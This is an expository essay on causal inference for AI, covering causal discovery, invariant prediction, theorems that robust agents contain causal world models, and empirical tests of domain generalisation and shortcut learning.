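In most applications, experts draw the graph from what they already know. An AI system that acts on a graph needs one that matches its surroundings, and Bareinboim and colleagues write in their introduction to causal reinforcement learning that most research assumes this match. Learning the graph from data would be much more convenient, and algorithms such as PC try to do so by looking for independences among the variables.

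One obstacle is that different graphs can imply the same independences. Suppose that stress causes poor sleep, which causes headaches. Then stress and headaches are unrelated among people who sleep equally well. But the same is true if headaches cause poor sleep and poor sleep causes stress, or if poor sleep causes both of the others. These three graphs are Markov equivalent, and an algorithm that uses only independences can't distinguish them, however much data it has. Yet reducing stress would prevent headaches only under the first graph.

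Some arrows are easier to learn. If stress and headaches were separate causes of poor sleep, they would be unrelated in the whole population but related among people who sleep equally badly. No other graph of these three variables produces that pattern, provided that no hidden variables are involved.

Learning a causal graph from independences also requires the faithfulness assumption, which is that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. A house with a thermostat can violate this assumption. The boiler burns more fuel when it is cold outside, which keeps the house at about 20 degrees. Fuel use and indoor temperature are then almost unrelated in the records, so an algorithm that assumes faithfulness may return a graph in which burning fuel doesn't heat the house. Exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths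 of the effects are drawn at random, but thermostats are designed to cancel the effect of the weather, and living bodies regulate themselves in similar ways.

Near-cancellation is a problem even without a thermostat. In 2003 the epidemiologist James Robins and colleagues proved that, when hidden common causes are possible, assuming faithfulness isn't enough to bound the errors of causal discovery uniformly at any sample size. For any particular faithful model, a good algorithm will get the right answer given enough data. But the amount needed depends on the true model, which nobody knows, and no amount is enough for every faithful model.

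In the simplest case, a variable X comes before Y, and the two may share a hidden cause. If we assume faithfulness, X has no effect on Y when they are uncorrelated. Suppose that X has an effect of 0.5 on Y, on a scale where a perfect correlation is 1, and that the hidden cause contributes −0.49, leaving a correlation of 0.01. With 10,000 records, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.02, so the algorithm will probably conclude that X has no effect. A million records would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.01, but if the hidden cause contributed −0.499, the correlation would be 0.001, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero even with a million records. For any sample size, there is a model in which X has a large effect on Y but the correlation is too small to detect reliably.

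A randomised trial doesn't have this problem. With 10,000 patients, half of them treated, the 95% margin of error for the difference in cure rates is at most about two percentage points, whatever the true difference is. Later researchers restored uniform guarantees for learning graphs by assuming that no relevant correlation is close to zero unless it is exactly zero. This assumption is much stronger than faithfulness, and it is hard to see how anyone would establish it for a new problem.

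### Learning causes from several environments

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposes a method that needs neither a graph nor faithfulness. It uses data from several environments, such as different countries or a laboratory before and after an intervention. The relation between an outcome and the full set of its direct causes should be the same in every environment, as long as nothing has changed the outcome's mechanism.

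For example, rainfall affects the wheat harvest, which in turn affects the price of wheat. A researcher has data from two countries with different climates and markets. She considers four sets of predictors for the harvest: none, rainfall, price, and both. For each set, she fits a regression and tests whether the relation and its errors are the same in both countries. The method returns only the predictors that appear in every set that passes. If the passing sets are rainfall alone and rainfall with price, it returns rainfall. If rainfall alone and price alone both pass, it returns nothing, because those sets share no predictor.

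The guarantee is that if each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most a fraction α of the time, then

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^{*})\ge 1-\alpha$$

where *S\** is the true set of direct causes and *Ŝ* is the set that the method returns. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that everything it returns is a real direct cause. The proof is short. The true set passes its own test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, anything common to all the passing sets must belong to it. The method also gives intervals for the sizes of the effects, which hold with probability at least 1 − 2α.

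This holds at any sample size, given valid tests. It seems to conflict with the result of Robins and colleagues, but the method controls only one kind of error. It rarely calls something a cause when it isn't, but it may miss real causes, so an empty answer isn't evidence that there are none. With data from only one environment, it almost always returns nothing. Peters and colleagues proved that in linear models with bell-curve noise, a separate intervention on each variable other than the outcome is enough to identify all the direct causes. In some graphs, one intervention on the right cause is enough.

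The guarantee also requires the mechanism that produces the outcome to be the same in every environment. A new fertiliser used in only one of the two countries would violate this. Peters and colleagues expect such a violation will usually make the method return fewer variables rather than wrong ones. The basic version also assumes linear effects and no hidden variable that affects both the outcome and its causes. The researchers extended the method to some models with hidden variables, but the computation becomes much harder.

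Even a correct answer doesn't guarantee good predictions in a third country. The mechanism that determines the harvest must also be the same there, and no test on data from the first two countries can show that it is.

### What each proof assumes

Data can refute some causal assumptions. For example, a graph with no direct arrow from stress to headaches may imply that the two are independent among people who sleep equally well, and a survey can show that they aren't. But even if a graph passes every such test, other graphs would pass the same tests. The table lists the main assumptions behind each result and the available checks.

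| Result | Main assumptions | What data can test |
|---|---|---|
| Back-door adjustment | The chosen variables block every back-door path, and the treatment affects none of them. Each group includes treated and untreated people. | Records show whether each group includes both. They can't in general rule out a hidden common cause, though a trial can expose one. |
| Transport formula | The trial was sound. Cure rates within each group are the same in both settings. The treatment doesn't affect group membership. | Records from the new setting sometimes contradict the cure rates. A trial there tests them directly. |
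| Partial transportability | The graph is right, and every mechanism that may differ has a marker. | If no model fits both the data and the diagram, something in the diagram is wrong. |
| Learning a graph with the PC algorithm | There are no hidden common causes. The data are faithful to the graph. | Some patterns of independence point to hidden variables. No sample can rule out near-cancellation. |
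| Invariant causal prediction | No environment changes the outcome's own mechanism. In the basic version, effects are linear and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes. | If every set of predictors fails its test, at least one assumption is probably false. |

The most convincing way to check a transported result is to run a small trial in the new city. A trial with 200 old patients would easily distinguish a cure rate of 40% from one of 10%. But the city would then be relying partly on its own trial, and less on the proof that a new trial was unnecessary.

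## Must a system that adapts well have learned causes?

Transport formulas use a causal model to predict what will happen in new conditions. Conversely, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if a system makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes, an observer can work out a causal model of its environment from those decisions. The proof doesn't depend on the system's design or training, so it covers a neural network fitted by statistical learning as well as a program that reasons over a graph.

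### Decisions under known changes

An agent here is anything that makes decisions to get a high payoff, such as a classifier or a doctor. The variables in its environment follow a causal model, which the agent need not know. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on some of the variables. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible average under the same conditions.

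Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. A local intervention might fix a dial at 5, add 3 to every reading, or swap yes and no. A mixture applies one of several local interventions, each with a stated probability. Richens and Everitt leave out changes such as making Y depend on X, because these only make sense if Y doesn't already cause X, and the proof can't assume any knowledge of the causal graph.

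The agent knows which intervention has taken place but can't practise in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor must make good decisions without experimenting on the patients.

They prove three theorems:

- **Optimal agents.** If an agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect the payoff, directly or through what the agent observes. This holds for almost all environments.
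- **Imperfect agents.** If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.
- **The converse.** Anyone who has the causal model can compute the best decision under any such change, for any payoff that depends on the model's variables. Small errors in the model cause proportionately small regret.

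Work on transportability had already shown that an exact causal model is enough for a system to adapt well. It left open whether a causal model is necessary, because a neural network might adapt by exploiting other regularities. The first two theorems rule out that possibility for agents that adapt broadly enough.

### Reading a causal effect from a bet

Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 1 or 0, and gets a payoff of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. We want to know *q*, the probability that Y is 1 if somebody sets X to 1. We can't see X or Y. We can only announce an intervention and watch how the agent bets.

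We announce a mixture: with probability *p* we will set Y to 0, and otherwise we will set X to 1 and let Y follow. Y will then be 1 with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. If *q* is above 0.5, a good agent bets on Y = 1 when *p* is small and on Y = 0 when *p* is large. It switches where

$$(1-p)\,q = 0.5$$

If the agent switches at *p* = 0.375, then *q* must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, which is its value in the direct model of the two-coin example. In the hidden-coin model, *q* is 0.5, so a good agent would abandon Y = 1 as soon as *p* rose above zero.

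We can learn the rest of the model in the same way. Suppose similar bets show that Y is 1 with probability 0.2 if somebody sets X to 0. This differs from the probability of 0.8 when X is set to 1, so X affects Y. Next we leave X alone, and the agent switches at about *p* = 0.19, which means that Y is now 1 with probability 0.62. If nothing else affects both X and Y, then X must be 1 in 70% of cases, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. We can therefore infer the distribution of X even though the agent never bet on it. The general proof works backwards like this from the payoff to its causes, and then to their causes. It assumes that the list of variables includes every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all.

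Suppose the agent may have a regret of up to 0.1. It can make either bet whenever (1 − *p*)*q* is between 0.45 and 0.55, because the two average payoffs differ by no more than 0.1. If the true value of *q* is 0.8, the agent might switch anywhere between *p* = 0.31 and *p* = 0.44, and we would estimate *q* to be between about 0.73 and 0.89. This range is still narrow enough to distinguish the direct model from the hidden-coin model. With a regret above about 0.23, agents in the two models could switch at the same point.

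Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, and the method had to identify the cause from the agent's decisions. With an allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in payoff between the two decisions before the shift, it still got the direction right in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the agent was simulated. The researchers computed the best decision and made the agent choose at random whenever the worse one was within the allowed regret. The simulation therefore shows that the method can work even when the agent makes mistakes, but it is no evidence that any trained system adapts this well.

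### How demanding are the premises?

Richens and Everitt argue that telling the agent what has changed, though it may seem unrealistic, makes the task easier, so any knowledge the task requires is also necessary for coping with unannounced changes. This seems right, but it also matters that the agent can't practise in the new conditions. If a system retrains there first, its later decisions may still reveal a causal model, but we couldn't conclude that it had that knowledge when the change occurred, because it may have learned some of it during the retraining.

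The most demanding premise is that the agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, and with every mixture of those interventions. A system can handle some shifts having learned very little about causes. In the example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, the classifier with the smallest worst-case error used none of the outcome's causes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned something about causes, though less than the full causal model. That is plausible, but they don't prove how much an agent must learn about causes to handle a given set of shifts.

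The theorems also assume that the agent's decision doesn't change anything else the payoff depends on. Predicting which pneumonia patients will die under current care satisfies this assumption, but choosing which patients to send home does not, because the choice affects who dies. The assumption excludes most robotics and game playing for the same reason. Richens and Everitt say it mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect to be able to remove it. But as proved, the 2024 theorems don't cover many of the decisions people most worry about handing to AI.

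Finally, "almost all environments" excludes some finely tuned ones. Suppose a farmer's payoff is proportional to the harvest, and a soil treatment makes harvests more variable without changing the average. An agent that maximises its average payoff can ignore the treatment, so its decisions won't reveal what the treatment does. Like the exceptions to the causal hierarchy theorem, such an exact balance has probability zero if the environment's parameters are drawn at random from a smooth distribution, but it may still occur in practice. The thermostat that misleads algorithms for learning graphs isn't an exception here, because the agent must also cope when somebody fixes the fuel supply, and then the weather does affect the indoor temperature.

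### What it means to have "learned" a causal model

The theorems describe what an observer can recover from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing decisions, and not how the agent represents anything. For example, the policy could be an enormous table that lists the right bet for every mixture. An observer who found the switch at 0.375 could work out that *q* is 0.8, even though the table contains no graph and no entry for *q*. Richens and Everitt therefore call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

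A finite machine can't store a separate entry for each of infinitely many mixtures, so a real agent would have to compute its decisions. A compact causal model would be an obvious way to do that, but this is a guess about engineering and isn't part of the proof.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. If a training method reliably produces agents that adapt broadly, the information that passive data lack must come from somewhere else, such as experiments or assumptions built into the method. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a classifier whose input is an effect of the label, as when a program predicts a disease from a symptom. If the classifier must keep working after known changes to either variable, its training data and built-in assumptions must determine that the disease causes the symptom and not the reverse. Records of who has the disease and the symptom generally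 won't settle this. But data on symptoms alone might help if they came from a place where something was known to have changed how common the disease was. If the symptom's frequency changed too, that would suggest that the disease causes it.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change their environment. It keeps the environment's rules fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other.

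A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal up to a given depth at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

The world model in this theorem is the list of probabilities of reaching each state after each action. The proof again recovers these probabilities from bets. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and we give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can move left first and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 presses, or move right first and then have the door open more than *k* times. Its first move commits it to one of the two. If the door opens 80% of the time, the best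 first move changes from right to left when *k* reaches about 80.

For an agent that doesn't choose at random, the error in a recovered probability *P* is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *n* is the greatest depth at which the agent meets its failure rate. A hundred presses require a depth of 201: the first move, and then two sub-goals for each press. With *P* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.04. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9) would allow the same accuracy at a depth of about 2,000. So an agent that can pursue very long goals must have an accurate world model encoded in its policy, even if it usually fails.

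By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only its next step even if its policy reveals nothing useful about the size of these probabilities. Its choices may show that one action is more likely to work than another, but not how likely either is.

The researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the worst-case assumption is stricter than necessary, although the environment was tiny.

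Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always come on together after a robot makes a certain move. The robot can plan for any goal if it knows how its actions change the pair, and it doesn't need to know whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light. It would need to know this if somebody disconnected the light. The 2025 theorem therefore covers more kinds of action than the 2024 theorem but yields less causal information.

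### Chance, hidden states and average performance

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent can reach one half by tossing a coin at every either-or choice, which reveals nothing. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the goals get longer, but the bound is looser.

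He also showed that simpler goals, each offering a choice between two sequences, are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, and the agent may aim either for one success or for a run of *s* failures. A run of seven failures has probability 0.21 and a run of eight has probability 0.17, so an optimal agent chooses the failures when *s* is seven or less and the success when *s* is eight or more. An observer who sees the agent switch at eight can conclude that the chance of success is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

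Cifuentes also found that the result for randomising agents holds even if the agent can't fully observe its environment. An agent could be unable to tell any two states apart and still have to know how likely each transition is. This is because the goals refer to the true states, and an agent can pursue them by moving at random until the required events have happened. Only its first decision, which commits it to an alternative, takes any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the agent could achieve such a goal without noticing, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The result can also fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If all states look the same, an agent can be optimal for those goals whatever the true transition probabilities are.

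*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent succeed at every goal with a limit on its average regret, which is closer to what tests measure. Regret here is the agent's shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. If the better of two opposite bets wins 80% of the time, an agent with a regret of at most 0.1 on this choice can pick the worse bet at most about 13% of the time. If the better bet wins only 51% of the time, the same regret limit doesn't restrict the agent's choice at all. Good average performance is therefore evidence of what the agent can predict when one outcome is clearly more likely, but little evidence of what it can predict when the odds are nearly even.

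For partly hidden environments, Nayebi used bets about future observations rather than about true states. Even perfect yes-or-no bets don't always reveal the underlying probabilities, because the best bet may be the same whether an event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. An observer can find the probability by repeatedly offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery, with different known odds each time. Nayebi also proved that low regret limits what an agent can forget. If two pasts end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that treats them alike must lose on at least one. However, he notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

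### Counterfactuals are still out of reach

All these theorems recover at most the effects of interventions. Nayebi proved that perfect knowledge of what each action does is not, in general, enough to answer counterfactual questions. His proof resembles the earlier example of a trial that can't show whether a treatment does nothing or helps some patients and harms others. It uses two environments in which a hidden fair coin determines the next state. The agent's action makes no difference in the first environment but reverses the coin's result in the second.

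An agent can behave identically in both environments and be optimal in each, so we can't infer from its policy what would have happened if it had acted differently. This problem doesn't arise if each action always has the same result in a given state, because no hidden randomness affects the outcome.

This limits how far the theorems can support trust. An agent could choose the best treatment for every group of patients even if no one could tell from its policy whether a particular patient who died would have lived with a different treatment. Someone investigating the death might need to know that.

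### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues argue that the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed response as a model.

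However, the response could be the same in every state. In a building that is always too cold, the best controller may simply leave the heating on, and nobody could learn anything from that about how heat moves through the building.

The newer theorems avoid this problem by requiring more of the agent. Richens and Everitt consider only tasks where the best policy depends on the environment, so no single decision is always right. The 2025 theorem uses long goals for a similar purpose. An observer can then recover specific probabilities, which is a much better reason to say that the agent has a model. However, these theorems apply only to very capable agents, whereas even a switch stuck in one position could be a good regulator in the older sense.

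### What follows for causal and statistical systems

If a system trained by statistical learning adapts as broadly as the 2024 theorems require, it has causal knowledge and is more than a collection of correlations. However large the model or dataset, a developer can't achieve that breadth with correlations that leave the causal structure undetermined. Classifying a system as causal or statistical by its training method therefore doesn't establish what it knows, and it is more useful to ask how broadly the system adapts.

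The theorems describe what would follow if a system's regret were low under a very large set of changes. They don't establish that any particular system meets that condition. A high test score covers only the changes in the test, and a system might get that score using a method that would fail under other changes. A developer who cited Richens and Everitt as proof that a product understands causes would be assuming that the product meets the condition, which is the hardest part to establish.

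The theorems also don't establish that a system's goals are good. Regret is measured against a payoff, and the proofs hold even if the payoff is harmful. The converse theorem shows that the same causal model can serve any payoff that depends on its variables. A system that ran a hospital solely to reduce costs could send patients home even if it knew exactly how likely each one was to die there.

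## Do causal methods do better on real shifts?

A system that copes with every possible change must have learned about causes, but most systems face only particular changes, such as a move to a new region or hospital. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested whether predictors that use only causes hold up better under changes like these, and found no case where they did. Other researchers argue that the usual tests leave out the changes that make non-causal predictors fail. Both claims have good evidence, and they are compatible.

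### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, mostly built from tables of personal data. The tasks include predicting whether someone has diabetes, earns at least $56,000, voted in a presidential election or will die in hospital after entering intensive care. Each dataset covers several settings, called domains. In the income task, the domains are regions of the United States, and the models had to predict incomes in New England after training on other regions. In the high blood pressure task, they had to make predictions about overweight and obese people after training on everyone else.

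The researchers sorted the inputs for each task by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner:

- **Causal** inputs almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
- **Arguably causal** inputs include all of these, plus plausible causes and inputs that may be both causes and effects.
- **Anti-causal** inputs are almost certainly effects of the outcome, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

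Education and past smoking counted as causes of diabetes. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people may eat differently after a diagnosis and insulin can make them gain weight. High blood pressure counted as anti-causal, meaning an effect of diabetes. The strict causal set was often small. For income, it had only 4 of the 23 inputs: age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation were only arguably causal, partly because people need money to study.

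Nastl and Hardt trained neural networks, ensembles of decision trees, and methods designed to withstand distribution shift on each set of inputs. For tasks with at least two large training domains, they added methods inspired by causal theory. They tried 50 settings of each method and kept the most accurate on held-out data from the training domains, so they did not use the new domain for tuning. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

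In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. Models using the arguably causal set also beat those using the strict causal set in every task. In seven tasks, models using the strict set did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

Models limited to the strict set of causal inputs were less accurate, and their accuracy usually didn't drop less in a new domain. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less for models with every input. The strict set had a clearly smaller drop in only one task, hospital mortality, and only because its model predicted the more common answer for everyone.

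Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. Models using only these inputs did no better than always giving the more common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding these inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. An input that doesn't change the best guess on its own can change it when combined with others. Suppose 10% of people have a disease and a symptom doubles the odds of it. The symptom alone raises the probability to only 18%, so the best guess is still "no disease". But if someone's other risk factors put the probability at 40%, the symptom raises it to 57%, and the best guess becomes "disease".

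The causal methods didn't do better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs either, in any of the eight tasks with enough domains to try them. Algorithms for discovering causes usually found none. The PC algorithm found causes in 4 of 14 tasks, and invariant causal prediction in 1 of 6. The PC algorithm also listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly an effect.

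The sorting surely contains some mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with single inputs moved in or out, and also tried 500 random sets of inputs in each of 14 tasks. The full set did worse than a smaller set in only one task, predicting whether students answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Removing the input that records which skill the question tests improved predictions for new schools. That input is almost certainly a cause, so the exception does not support causal selection.

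A more serious limitation is that the theory requires all the direct causes of the outcome, and these tables rarely contain them all. The study therefore tests using only the known causes, which is what a practitioner could actually do. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data.

### The worst case and the likely case

The theory says that causal inputs are best in the worst case. Suppose interventions may change the inputs by any amount, but the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. A predictor that uses all the direct causes in the right way then satisfies

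$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;E_Q\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big]$$

Here *f* is the predictor, θ its settings, ℓ the penalty for an error, and 𝒬 the set of all conditions such interventions could produce. The formula finds the largest average penalty for each θ across the conditions in 𝒬, then picks the θ with the smallest such penalty.

Suppose a causal input predicts Y correctly 70% of the time everywhere, and an anti-causal input is right 90% of the time in training. If interventions can change the anti-causal input by any amount, its accuracy could fall to zero, so the causal input has the better worst case. But the anti-causal input still predicts better in a new setting as long as its accuracy there stays above 70%. Giving a model both inputs wouldn't change this, because ordinary training would teach it to follow the anti-causal one whenever they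 disagreed.

The better choice therefore depends on how likely a severe shift is. Suppose accuracy with the anti-causal input usually falls to 75% but occasionally falls to 10%. Average accuracy is still above 70% if the severe shift happens less than about 8% of the time. Those odds might be acceptable for sorting holiday photos but not for use in a hospital.

Nastl and Hardt saw the same pattern in simulations where they gradually increased the size of a shift. Using every input was best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal inputs, in which case causal inputs alone did better. The theorem also assumes that the mechanism behind every input may change. The diagrams of Jalaldoust and colleagues can rule out some of these changes, so their best classifier could rely on an effect of the outcome.

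Nastl and Hardt suggest that real shifts in such tables may be mild because a new domain may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If the odds of the outcome for each kind stay about the same, the same rule is best in every domain. More inputs could make this condition easier to meet. For example, a model given people's occupations can adjust when a region has more doctors, but a model given only their age, sex, race and birthplace can't.

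### Invariant risk minimisation

In an image, no single pixel is a cause, so nobody can sort the inputs by hand. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which tries to learn suitable features from several environments. It looks for a representation Φ of the data such that the same classifier *w*, applied to that representation, is the best one in every environment:

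$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w,\Phi)\quad\text{where}\quad R_e(w,\Phi)\le R_e(v,\Phi)\ \text{ for every } v \text{ and } e$$

Here *Rₑ*(*w*, Φ) is the average error of *w* in environment *e*, and *v* is any other classifier applied to the same representation. Ordinary training minimises the same sum without the constraint. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the practical version of IRM replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows as *w* moves away from the best classifier in each environment.

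Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. The labels are deliberately wrong a quarter of the time, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. This makes colour a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but need not hold in a new setting. The best classifier based on colour would be 90% confident in the first training environment and 80% confident in the second. No single colour classifier is best in both, so IRM should learn not to use colour. In the test, ordinary training was right about 17% of the time and IRM about 67%.

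Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues soon showed that IRM can fail. In their linear models, IRM needs more training environments than there are independent spurious features. Otherwise, a predictor that relies on spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training error than the predictor IRM is supposed to find. For non-linear models, they constructed predictors that nearly satisfy the constraint in training but act like ordinary ones when the test data differ enough from the training data.

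The choice of training data may matter more than the method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that existing methods' accuracy in their worst environment came much closer to their typical accuracy when the researchers added an environment to ColoredMNIST where colour mostly indicated the wrong label. When colour's link to the label varies across the training data, an ordinary learner gains less by relying on colour.

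IRM also did poorly against ordinary training on more natural images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best results on every dataset. They also pointed out that a method designed for unseen domains is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without looking at those domains. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), most of the gains claimed before DomainBed came from inconsistent evaluation.

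### Tests from 2025 and 2026

IRM had only a small advantage in a test on a version of ColoredMNIST. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports accuracy after the shift for models trained on 500 and 2,000 images, with a model that saw only grey images for comparison.

| Training images | Ordinary training | IRM | Grey images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69% | 72% | 82% |
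| 2,000 | 90% | 91% | 93% |

IRM's lead was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. This test was probably milder than the original, because ordinary training could hardly have reached 90% if it had relied mainly on a colour cue that then reversed. In both rows, removing the colour worked better than using IRM to detect that the colour was unreliable.

Much larger gains are possible when a spurious cue dominates the training data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that trains for the worst case among plausible new conditions, using a few unlabelled examples from the new setting. Compared with ordinary training, it improved accuracy by 39% on Waterbirds, where a photo's background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. It also improved accuracy by 50% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits,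 and by 7% on ColoredMNIST. These results support preparing for severe shifts, but the method needs no causal graph. Several other methods in the same comparison did worse than ordinary training.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, blame many of the failures on a shortage of training domains. Methods like IRM are provably sound if the domains are varied enough, but a developer with three or four domains can't check whether they are. A method that forces its features to look alike in every domain may also discard information about the real causes. Vuong and colleagues note that averaging several trained models has beaten ordinary training by a large margin, and argue that averaging helps keep the information about causes.

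Correcting a shortcut is also difficult when nobody knows what it is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested whether the best corrected model for one image dataset could be chosen by its score on held-out validation data. This worked with accurate labels for the shortcut, although models with similar validation scores sometimes performed very differently in the final test. With labels from an automatic detection tool, it was basically no better than choosing a model at random.

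Training against shortcuts can make a system worse at ordinary cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tuned two models that answer questions about images, using questions where a spurious correlation suggests the wrong answer. As the share of such questions in the tuning data rose, both models improved on kinds of spurious correlation they had not been tuned on, but became less accurate on questions with no spurious correlation.

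### Shortcuts in medicine

Some of the clearest failures come from chest X-rays. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in images from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, the network rated the one with pneumonia as more likely to show it 93% of the time on new images from the same systems, but only 82% of the time on images from a third. Ranking images only by hospital system would have scored 86% on the first test. A network could also identify the hospital system from the image almost perfectly.

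Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly by the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. The tube is anti-causal, because patients get it after diagnosis. Testing the model at a new hospital might not expose the problem if that hospital treats patients in the same way. But the tube is missing in untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful. As with the asthma patients in the pneumonia project, the shift comes from what people use the model for.

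Expert knowledge of what the inputs mean can help. Nastl and Hardt describe a study of models that predicted outcomes from hospital records. When the hospital changed its computer system in 2008, the accuracy of models trained on the raw records fell sharply. Accuracy fell much less when experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. This supports causal modelling only if the groups reflect causal relationships, which nobody established.

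Pichler and Hartig (2023) found a clearer benefit from choosing inputs with a causal graph in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, but they used simulated data. They trained models to predict lung cancer from observational data. One model used smoking and diet, the inputs chosen from the causal graph. The other also used lung volume, a shared effect that distorts the estimated effect of smoking. Adding lung volume made predictions more accurate on data of the same kind, but less accurate in a simulated randomised trial, where the old correlations no longer held.

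### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most tests of robustness couldn't reveal the benefit of avoiding spurious correlations. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate after a shift, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This pattern would break down if a shift made spurious cues harmful, because the models that relied on those cues most would do well before the shift and badly after it.

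Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious cues, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They audited leading datasets, including some from DomainBed, and found that most show accuracy on the line. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identifies suitable tests as those where non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker.

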